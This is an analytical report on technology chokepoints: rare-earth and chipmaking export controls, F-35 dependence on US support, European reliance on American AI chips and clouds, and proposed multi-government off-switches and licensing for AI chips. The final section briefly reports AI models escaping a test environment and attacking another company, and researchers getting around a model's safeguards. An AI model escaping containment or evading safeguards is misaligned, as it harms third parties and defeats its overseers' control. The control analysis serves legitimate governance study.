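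China's rare earth rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule and the older American rule on controlled parts. China would normally have refused licences for military users. It would have reviewed applications case by case when the goods were for making advanced chips or chipmaking machines, or for AI research with possible military uses. A Dutch company could therefore have needed American permission to sell a machine to China and Chinese permission to obtain magnets for it.

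Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff in response. He and Xi Jinping reached a truce on 30 October, and China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on its blacklists. China thus won a concession on American export controls before the main provisions of its own measures had taken effect.

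The truce left the April 2025 licensing rule in place, although China agreed to make some licences easier to get. The rule has no end date, so China can slow deliveries of the original seven metals again even if the October measures do not return.

Rare earths show that a country can use this kind of control without making the most advanced chips, as long as it supplies something essential that its rivals cannot quickly replace. They do not show that China could match every American restriction, because withholding magnets can stop a factory in Chicago but does not get SMIC an EUV machine.

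### How the levers compare

| Lever | Likely time to take effect | What it reaches | Main cost to the country or company using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell machines | Years | Future chip production | Lost sales and more competition from Chinese toolmakers |
| Withholding service and parts | Months to several years | Machines already in Chinese factories | Lost service income and conflict between allies |
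| Remote disabling, if Bloomberg's report is right | Almost immediate | EUV machines in Taiwan | Loss of most of the world's advanced chips |
| Rare-earth licences | Weeks | Foreign manufacturers with small stocks | Lost sales and investment in rival suppliers |

China's rare-earth controls worked within weeks because carmakers kept few magnets in stock. Magnets are small, durable and cheap compared with the cars they go into, so a company that has run short once can afford to keep a year's supply. A chip factory can store spare lasers too, but it still needs ASML's specialists to keep visiting.

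Finding a new supplier takes a long time for both magnets and chipmaking machines. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New magnet factories take years to build, but other countries already know how to make magnets, and Japan does so commercially. Only ASML has so far sold EUV machines. The Netherlands and the United States can therefore probably keep their power over chipmaking longer than China can keep its power over magnets, but China can do more damage in the first two months.

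## The F-35 and Europe's dependence on American technology

European air forces fly the F-35, an American stealth fighter that relies on parts, software and data from the United States. Washington could probably ground most of these jets within months by ending its support, much as a Chinese factory's lithography machines would fail one after another without ASML's engineers. There is no evidence that Washington can switch the jets off, as many Europeans feared in early 2025. Europe also gets most of its AI chips and cloud computing from American companies. The effect of losing access to them would depend mainly on whether users own the chips or rent them.

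### The kill-switch scare of 2025

In early March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sending military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European newspapers began to ask whether it could also disable weapons that allies had bought. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company that works with Lockheed Martin, the F-35's maker, told the newspaper Bild that the aircraft's kill switch was more than just a rumour. According to Fortune (2025), the fear was that a switch was hidden among the F-35's millions of lines of code.

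Several buyers denied that the F-35 could be shut down remotely. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said, "We have no indication that this is possible." The Swiss defence ministry went further and said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics. Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently* reproduces the ministry's statement. Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025) reports that the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch."

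These denials are weaker evidence than they sound, partly because the programme office and Lockheed Martin want to keep selling the aircraft. Vansina added that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft", but having no indication of a switch does not mean that anyone has checked for one. Switzerland had not yet received an F-35 to examine. When a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the government could rule out a kill switch, the government cited the programme office's assurance, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2025). It also acknowledged that it did not have the source code for all its American weapons.

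Lars Peder Haga of the Royal Norwegian Air Force Academy gave a better reason to doubt the rumour. He was 99% sure there was no switch, because a hidden way into the aircraft would be a security hole that an enemy could find and use. The United States flies more F-35s than anyone else, so it would endanger its own fleet unless only the exported aircraft had the switch.

### What an F-35 needs from the United States

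TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes in detail how the aircraft depends on American support. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, hold rights to much of the technical data needed for repairs. Many of the electronic units are sealed for export-control reasons and must go back to designated workshops for repair, so the customer's technicians never learn to fix them. Smuggling in replacements would be very difficult because the parts are complex and precisely made.

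A customer may not even control the parts stored on its own bases. According to Norway's Red Party, the country's defence ministry has confirmed that the United States owns the F-35 parts stored in Norway and decides who gets them.

The F-35 also needs up-to-date information about the radars and air defences it may meet. Ground staff load this information before a flight in a mission data file, which the aircraft uses to identify threats and to plot the route on which they are least likely to detect it. An American unit programs and tests these files for foreign customers, who pay the full cost but may not run independent tests outside the United States.

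The files and software updates reach the aircraft through a network called ALIS, which also handles maintenance records and orders for parts. A newer system, ODIN, is slowly replacing it. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS told Breaking Defense that F-35s could fly without the updates but that enemy air defences would be much more likely to shoot them down.

Israel is the only customer known to have negotiated an exemption from most of this dependence. It can install its own software, operate outside ALIS and ODIN, and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory but received a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, whom TWZ quotes.

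### How long the aircraft could keep flying

The Swiss defence ministry's *Faktenblatt Air2030* (2023) gives the most precise estimate. The ministry expects to be able to protect Swiss airspace and continue training for at least six months with the borders completely closed and no parts arriving. Haga thought that all of Norway's aircraft would be grounded within months. Pettyjohn said only that a cut-off would "quickly" hobble the aircraft. When a Dutch member of parliament asked how long the country's stocks of parts would last, the government gave no figure and replied that it had sized the stocks for normal readiness, based on long experience with its suppliers.

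The F-35 is hard to keep in service even with full American support. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2026 that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44% of the time in fiscal year 2025, down from 67% in fiscal year 2021. In a fleet of 36, the number Switzerland originally planned to buy, about 16 aircraft would be usable on an average day, and only nine of those could perform every mission. GAO identified a lack of spare parts as one of the problems, and a country without American supplies would have to strip some of its aircraft to repair the others.

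Six months is more believable for Switzerland than for a country at war. Policing peaceful airspace takes few aircraft and little knowledge of enemy radars, but a Dutch squadron facing Russian air defences would need a lot of both from the first day.

The United States has withheld support for fighters before. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and kept aircraft and parts that Turkey had already paid for. This worked like an export control because Turkey never received the aircraft.

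Ukraine's experience is closer to what Europeans fear. RBC-Ukraine's *How long can Ukraine's F-16s last without US support?* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the United States partly stopped supporting Ukraine's F-16s, an older American fighter. The halt may have affected software updates for a pod that jams enemy radar. Haga thought the updates had probably stopped briefly and then resumed. Ukraine had received its F-16s from European countries, so the United States kept influence over the aircraft even after they changed owners.

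### The Dutch "jailbreak"

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone," meaning that the owner could avoid depending on American software by removing the maker's restrictions and installing other software. He did not explain how. He also said that an F-35 without further updates would still be better than other fighters.

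Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, points out that cracking the software could prompt the United States to stop supplying parts, which cracked software would not replace. The Dutch would also have to produce their own mission data.

Tuinman's successor, Derk Boswijk, was more cautious. He told parliament on 17 March that Tuinman had described a very unlikely and undesirable situation, and that the Netherlands still fully supported the F-35 programme. He gave this same answer in *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen* (2026) when asked whether a jailbreak was technically possible, whether the contracts allowed it and whether the government would consider it. In *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders* (2026), he declined to speculate about what a halt in American parts and maintenance would cost the Dutch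 economy. His answers reveal little about whether a jailbreak could be done, because a minister has good reasons not to discuss hacking an ally's aircraft in public.

### Whether Washington would do it

Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that the dependence is real but thinks Europeans have more urgent weaknesses. In RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, he argues that if the United States ended F-35 support during a war, it would be trying to stop an ally from defending itself. Almost every NATO member would then have much bigger problems than its F-35s, because it also relies on American forces to destroy enemy air defences, coordinate operations and resupply munitions. Bronk thinks replacing all American weapons within a decade is almost impossible, and he advises Europeans to keep buying the F-35.

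Bronk's argument is convincing if the danger is a Russian attack, but less so if it is a quarrel between allies. Bronk himself notes that President Trump repeatedly refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, which flies the F-35. In such a dispute, Washington could gain an advantage just by hinting that parts might arrive late. Doing so would also hurt the United States, since European companies make important sections of the aircraft and other customers would notice.

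Most buyers have stayed with the F-35. Portugal and Canada said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their options, but Canada did not cancel its contract. Switzerland confirmed its purchase in March 2026. It will buy fewer than 36 aircraft, but Defence Blog's *Swiss government reduces F-35 fighter jet order* (2026) attributes the cut to rising costs, not distrust. European governments are moving somewhat away from American weapons in general. *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that they are spending more of their defence money in South Korea, France and Israel.

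### Owning chips, renting them and updating their software

A European organisation that owns its chips would be much less vulnerable than an air force with F-35s. The Jülich research centre in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia chips in its JUPITER supercomputer, and they would keep running if American sales to Europe stopped. Some would break, but not many. Meta recorded roughly 200 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, the loss would be about 8% of the chips a year.

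The main harm to the owner would be falling behind. Suppose it retired a fifth of its chips each year and could not replace them, while the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year. Its share of the world total would fall to about a quarter of its original level after one year and to 6% after two.

The Biden administration's tier system of January 2025 already showed Europeans that such limits could apply to them. Its list of 18 close allies included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Others, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced limits on their chip imports if the Trump administration had enforced the system.

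Renting AI chips through a cloud provider is riskier than owning them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group. If one of them closed a customer's account, the customer would immediately lose its computing power and any models and data it had not copied elsewhere. Putting the data centre in Frankfurt does not help if an American company controls who can log in. The US government already uses its power over chip supplies to restrict what Chinese companies can rent abroad.

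Owners of American chips also depend on American software. Nvidia's drivers and its CUDA programming tools run on the owner's machines, so they would keep working if updates stopped. But the owner would get no fixes for newly discovered security flaws, and could not load replacement firmware without Nvidia's signature. New AI models might also need features missing from the old software. AI chips, unlike the F-35, have a community of engineers who could get round some of these problems, since much of the software used to run AI models is open source and anyone may modify it.

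| What the user depends on | Effect if the American supplier stops | Likely time to take effect | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips for its own data centre | No replacements or expansion | Years | The chips it has |
| Rented computing | Loss of access | Minutes to days | Copies stored elsewhere |
| Updates for software on its own machines | No security fixes or new features | Weeks to years | The last version installed |

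AI models that customers reach over the internet belong in the second row, because the provider can refuse the next request. Switching to another model may not help, because several models may rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*).

### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The best-known European dispute over a withdrawn American service concerns the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions named Khan and barred American companies from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his email. Court staff said that Microsoft had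 cancelled his address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft gave a different version, saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection" but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The two versions can both be largely true, since one is about a single user and the other about the whole institution. Microsoft's statement did not make clear whether the company or the court had closed the email account. Either way, the prosecutor lost his email because of an American sanctions order, in a country whose government supports the court.

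In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company owned by the German government. The court could do this because office software has reasonable substitutes. A laboratory that trained its models on 10,000 rented Nvidia chips would have far more trouble replacing them at short notice.

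Microsoft does not dispute that it withdrew services in a second case, which involved AI directly. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. An Israeli official said the decision had not damaged the military's capabilities, and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings before Microsoft acted. A customer with a few weeks' warning and an alternative provider can apparently limit the disruption. Switching providers was harder for Khan because the sanctions applied to every American company.

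### What governments mean by sovereignty

Governments use "sovereignty" to mean several different powers, and sometimes claim one when critics are asking about another. The Swiss defence ministry says that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons to defend itself. This is a claim about legal authority, which Switzerland would still have even if a lack of spare parts grounded all its F-35s.

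The Dutch government guaranteed in March 2025 that it had "operational sovereignty" over its American weapons. In the same answer, it said that an American block on spare parts would affect the weapons' use and how long its forces could keep operating. The two statements are consistent only if operational sovereignty means the right to give the orders, not the ability to keep operating without the supplier, which the Dutch do not fully have. The government rejected the idea that it needed the source code to be sovereign, partly because buying access would be expensive and American law restricts it. It added that in many cases it lacked the expertise to maintain the software.

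Sovereignty can also mean the power to change supplier. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. European buyers of AI chips are in a similar position, because no European company makes comparable chips in large numbers. The Jülich centre has legal authority over JUPITER and could keep it running for years, but it could not replace Nvidia with a European supplier.

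### European measures in 2025 and 2026

European efforts to strengthen legal authority have concentrated on cloud computing. In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which scores cloud services on eight criteria, including their exposure to foreign law and the origin of their technology. The Commission wrote it for a six-year, €180 million purchase of cloud services for EU institutions. A European company that runs Nvidia chips could score well on the legal criterion but badly on the supply-chain criterion, which has the largest weight, at 20%. The framework cannot remove that weakness, and the purchase, at €30 million a year, is too small to change the market.

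Microsoft responded to European worries in April 2025 by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary. The second promise is more useful for keeping services running, because a court case could take months and Microsoft might lose. But the partners would still need machines to run the code and people who understood it.

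The Commission's most ambitious plan for AI computing, also from April 2025, would support up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. At $25,000 a chip, one site would need $2.5 billion of chips, most of them probably from Nvidia. The plan would reduce Europe's reliance on rented American computing by making Europe a bigger buyer of American chips. That makes sense if the aim is to keep operating during a dispute, but it would do little to help Europe change suppliers.

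The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. Providers can require at most two months' notice and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027 they may not charge for switching. These rules should help a customer who is unhappy with the price or service, but they would help much less in a case like Khan's, because a provider under American sanctions law might have to cut the customer off before the move was complete.

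Changing chip suppliers is much harder. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 set a goal of 20% of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that the share was likely to reach only 11.7%. Even meeting the goal would not necessarily give Europe an alternative to Nvidia, because it covers all kinds of chips.

The Dutch government wants to rely less on defence suppliers outside Europe over the next five years. In 2025, the defence ministry made 28% of its equipment purchases together with European partners, against a target of 40% (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026). This is an imperfect measure of independence, because European countries can jointly buy an American weapon. The ministry was still working out an exact definition. Members of the Dutch senate have asked for a fuller assessment of where dependence on the United States is undesirably large (Eerste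 Kamer, 2026). Their list includes spare parts, maintenance, cloud services and AI infrastructure.

### Whether a chip without a switch is safe to buy

The F-35 case suggests that a supplier does not need a kill switch if it can withhold parts and updates. That would weaken one argument for buying Nvidia's chips, which is that because the company says they have no kill switch, buyers will keep what they have paid for whatever Washington later decides.

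The reply is much stronger for aircraft than for chips in the buyer's own data centre. An F-35 is a single complicated machine that wears out as it flies and needs new intelligence about its enemies, whereas a data centre has thousands of interchangeable chips and can keep working when some fail. A European government with 10,000 chips could buy 1,000 spares for $25 million, and at Meta's failure rate they would last more than a year. If it also kept copies of its models and employed its own engineers, it could probably run its existing AI services through a long dispute.

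Updates are a harder problem, because firmware that fixes a security flaw could also add a licence check. An owner who refused all further updates would be left with every flaw that researchers found later. Disconnecting the chips from outside networks would reduce the danger, but it would rule out many of the services the owner bought them for.

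## Off-switches under an international agreement

A European buyer may see an American off-switch as a threat. Some AI safety researchers want several governments to jointly control a switch that covers every country's chips, including American ones, so that these governments could halt AI development if it became too dangerous. There is no such agreement, and no existing chips could enforce one.

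### Why a sales ban cannot halt AI development

A halt means stopping AI from becoming more capable anywhere in the world. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives four reasons governments might want one: AI systems could escape human control, terrorists could misuse them, the race to build them could start a war, and a small group could use them to seize power. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

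If the danger comes from the most advanced models, whoever builds them, a ban on selling chips to China does not address most of it. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, and the export rules do not limit what American companies do with them at home. The ban also does not stop China from using the chips it already has.

A worldwide stop to chip production would bind every country. Barnett and colleagues include it among five plans for a halt because advanced chip factories are few, large and fragile, and rival states could easily check that they had closed. They think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control of existing chips, if governments acted soon enough. But the equivalent of 20 million H100s would keep running, and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing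 power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, after three years a fixed stock of chips could train models that would have needed 27 times as many chips at the start.

Remote shutdown could stop chips that have already been delivered, if they had the mechanism. Petrie suggested in 2024 that regulators who discovered a dangerous AI ability could stop issuing usage licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this approach in a "pause button" for AI. The paper proposes banning training runs of more than 10^25 operations and enforcing the ban with limits built into chips, records of who holds them, and legal rules such as export controls and production quotas. Of these tools, it calls only offline licensing a "controllable pause button", because licensing could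 stop chips after delivery.

### From a warning to a stopped chip

Suppose that five governments hold keys, three of them must sign each usage licence, and a licence lasts 30 days. A halt might go like this:

1. Inspectors notice an undeclared training run from a data centre's power use and network traffic, or a developer reports that its new model has a dangerous ability.
2. The five governments examine the evidence and decide which chips to stop.
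3. At least three of them refuse to sign new licences for those chips.
4. The chips keep working until their current licences expire. If the owners' renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, half the chips stop within 15 days and the rest by day 30.
5. Inspectors check that power use at the site has fallen and look for chips that should have stopped but haven't.
6. When at least three governments agree that it is safe to resume, they sign new licences.

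The fourth step is too slow for an emergency. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could finish ten training runs of 10^25 operations each before the last licence expired.

An ordinary power switch is much faster. Koopmanschap and Barten propose moving all AI chips into monitored buildings, where the operator could cut the power from a single point as a last resort. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to data-centre controls, including kill switches, but say that controls built into the hardware lack even working prototypes.

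However, a government could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. If the chips' licences had expired by then, the chips would still not run. Under an agreement, licences would therefore be more useful for keeping chips off than for turning them off.

A halt also needs to come before developers finish training a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that only a few chips can run the trained model. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If the halt came after training, governments would have to control small groups of chips everywhere.

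Refusing every licence would stop a hospital's AI system along with the dangerous ones. Barnett wants harmless existing systems to keep running, but a simple licence check cannot identify them, since the same chip can train a model or answer a patient's question. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more selective design, the enclosed supervising processor that Ansari prefers to scattered off-switches. The processor would monitor data entering and leaving the chip, and could block large training runs while allowing approved work. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

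### Three keys out of five

If five governments shared control of a chip, each would keep its own private key, and the chip would store the five matching public keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a signature check of this kind for firmware updates, in which the device counts how many different authorised parties have signed. With that count, one government could not meet a three-signature requirement by signing three times.

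If three of five must sign a licence, two governments that want to stop the chips will fail, because the other three can license them. Two governments that want to keep the chips running against the wishes of the rest will also fail, because they are one signature short. Any three that withhold consent can stop everyone's chips, including those of the two that disagree. A different number changes the balance:

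| Signatures required | Fewest governments that can license a chip | Fewest that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
| Two of five | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 |

Who the five are matters at least as much as the number. Each licence is for a particular chip, so three governments could license their own chips and refuse a rival's. If the key-holders were the United States, Japan, the European Union, China and India, the first three could shut down China's chips and keep their own running. China would be unlikely to accept that. The United States would have a similar complaint, because any three of the others could stop its chips, which it can now run without anyone's permission.

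Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major powers to insist on a veto over changes to the rules that chips enforce. Without one, the other states could, for example, approve an update that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. (They say that if k of n votes are enough to approve a change, a state needs n − k votes to block it. It actually needs one more: with three of five required, two votes cannot block anything.)

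Aarne and Petrie suggest that a usage licence could require a signature from only one of the major powers, so a chip would stop only if they all refused to sign. The United States and China might both accept this, since each could always license its own chips. For the same reason, the arrangement could not stop either of them from breaking the agreement. It would still work against smugglers, terrorists and countries without a signing key.

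The three-of-five rule would appeal most to countries that now have no say. A European government worried about American control would probably prefer a switch that requires the consent of three governments to one that Washington could use alone. Smaller countries might get nothing from the rule unless a group of them shared a key, as Aarne and Petrie propose. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that states might agree to a rule under which they could be outvoted if they were unsure which of them would be. The United States seems unlikely to agree on that basis, because it knows it has the most chips to lose.

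Requiring all five signatures would be riskier, because a government that had secretly disabled the check on its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie discuss this danger for firmware that expires after, say, three months, and suggest letting a majority extend the old version if the key-holders cannot agree on a new one.

Under majority control, three governments could cheat by announcing a halt while secretly signing licences for their own hidden data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each key in a device that numbers every signature, so that its holder could not sign two conflicting documents unnoticed, but they leave the details to later research. Proving that a government has not signed something is harder than proving that it has, and would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key, according to *Technical Options for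 Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

### What is ready and what is missing

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts twenty hardware controls into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The controls most useful for checking compliance with a treaty tend to be the least developed. Governments could use on-site inspections now, but shared cryptographic control of training runs is rated "speculative", the lowest category, and has no prototype. Nobody has settled who would choose the key-holders, how they would manage the keys or what would happen if a key-holder failed to respond in time.

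Researchers have proposed sharing the authority to disable chips among several countries, but have not designed an arrangement in detail. Sharing it is meant to overcome Ansari's main objection to remote disablement, which is "political, not technical". The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states. The IAEA has no power to turn off a reactor remotely, so governments would have to give up more control under a treaty with off-switches than they have for nuclear energy.

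Chips would have to meet a lower technical standard under an inspection system like the IAEA's. A government with its own chip laboratories could probably break into some of its chips, however well protected, but Ansari argues that it is enough for the attack to leave traces that inspectors can find. This would work only if other governments were prepared to respond to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their study, which is technical, leaves open who would run the system and what the response would be.

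Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four include kill switches, three include firmware-based licensing, and one of these includes both, so six of the eight rely at least partly on stopping chips. The proposals differ widely on when chips should be stopped. Four set a strict limit on training, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. At the lowest limit, governments would be stopping training runs that many more companies could afford.

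### Concentrated power

Whoever could stop the world's AI chips would have enormous power over other countries' economies and armed forces. The standard reply to this concern is that the keys would be shared. Petrie and colleagues add that governments would impose controls anyway if they came to think AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that a shared system could be more open and preserve more privacy than the alternatives.

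Sharing keys does not help if one country can secretly tamper with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each make a supervising processor, and that every device contain both and lock if their outputs differ. They consider it tolerable for overhead to rise, for example, from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The design would prevent either bloc from secretly exempting its own chips. But either bloc could hide a fault in its processor that makes the outputs differ, which would let it lock everyone's chips.

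*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would combine shared and concentrated power. Member states would make all the latest chips and could require that diverted chips stop working. They could also require several parties to approve the largest training runs. Stopping diverted chips would mainly restrain outsiders, much as export controls do, whereas joint approval would restrain members too.

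No arrangement could permanently bind a country that makes its own chips, because it could start producing chips without the off-switch. But Petrie and colleagues expect this to happen gradually enough for others to notice and react.

An off-switch might also make cheating more tempting. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two rivals, each of which values keeping the agreement at 1 and values both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Winning is worth V. If C is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins if it does not, cheating does not pay as long as:

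V × (1 − C) × p < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, neither side gains by cheating unless its chance of winning is at least 74%. If winning is worth 2, that threshold falls to 56%. These values are guesses, and real governments would not agree on them, but the model shows why it matters how quickly the other side can respond.

When an agreement relies only on inspections, a government that catches its rival cheating can resume training at once. If its chips are locked, it must first get them unlocked, while a rival that has found a way around the lock pulls further ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on inspections would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips. Under the three-of-five rule, the government that had obeyed would need two others to sign its licences, which they might do within hours if they believed the accusation.

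### Abuse by governments

A government could also use the switch against its own people, for example by refusing licences to a newspaper, a university or a competitor of a favoured company. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards, including court review, whistleblower protection, public reports and limits on the kinds of controls regulators can impose. These safeguards would help most in countries where courts can overrule the government.

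Aarne and Petrie would build some protection into the hardware, so that even an unlicensed chip could always do small computations or run models the authorities had approved as safe. A government that refused to license a university's chips could then stop it from training a large new model, but not from using the tools it already had. However, they expect this guarantee to be very difficult to build into early versions, which would therefore offer the least protection.

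Barnett and colleagues accept that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but they argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all. That is a good reason to act early if dangerous AI is coming, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that such AI is coming.

### Chips that nobody can find

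A halt would fail if someone could train a dangerous model on chips outside the system. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

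Small sites are very hard to spot from outside. Assuming that the chips work at 40% of full speed, a hidden site would need this long to reach the limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues:

| H100s at the site | Time to perform 10^25 operations | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a month | An unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | Nine to ten months | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
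| 100 | About eight years | Something the size of a 12-metre container |

A site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit within a year while looking like an ordinary building. Methods that let distant sites train one model together would make hiding chips even easier. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models need less computing power, finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail.

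They are more optimistic about new chips, because so few factories make them that inspectors could follow each one from production to a monitored building. Usage licences would add some protection if a chip disappeared on the way. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government moves chips to a secret site and claims to have lost them. Whether the claim was true would matter much less if other governments could be sure that nobody was licensing those chips. Licences would not help with older chips that run without them.

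Barnett's first recommendation is therefore to find and track existing hardware now, before deciding whether to halt anything. Barnett would also discourage sales to small buyers, who could rent chips in large data centres instead, and would require the next generation of chips to prove their location in order to work. This requirement would make location checks a form of remote shutdown.

Tracking would require rivals to let inspectors into sensitive places, possibly including military data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the United States and China, which would then bring in their allies. But chips can fit in a suitcase and are much harder to count than nuclear missiles, so START is better evidence that rivals can accept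 inspections than that inspectors would find every chip.

### Ordering a company to shut down a model

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US Congress on 23 July 2026 that would create a "kill switch" for AI models rather than chips. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for having no way to shut its model down, and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

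The bill followed an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In such a case, an order under the bill could stop the model much faster than an expiring licence could, because the company would use its own controls. The order would apply to the company without disabling its chips, so they could run a different model a minute later. It could not stop a stolen copy on someone else's chips or a model run by a foreign company outside American jurisdiction.

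US restrictions under export law had already led to two models going offline the previous month. In June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored the models after the department lifted the restrictions later that month.
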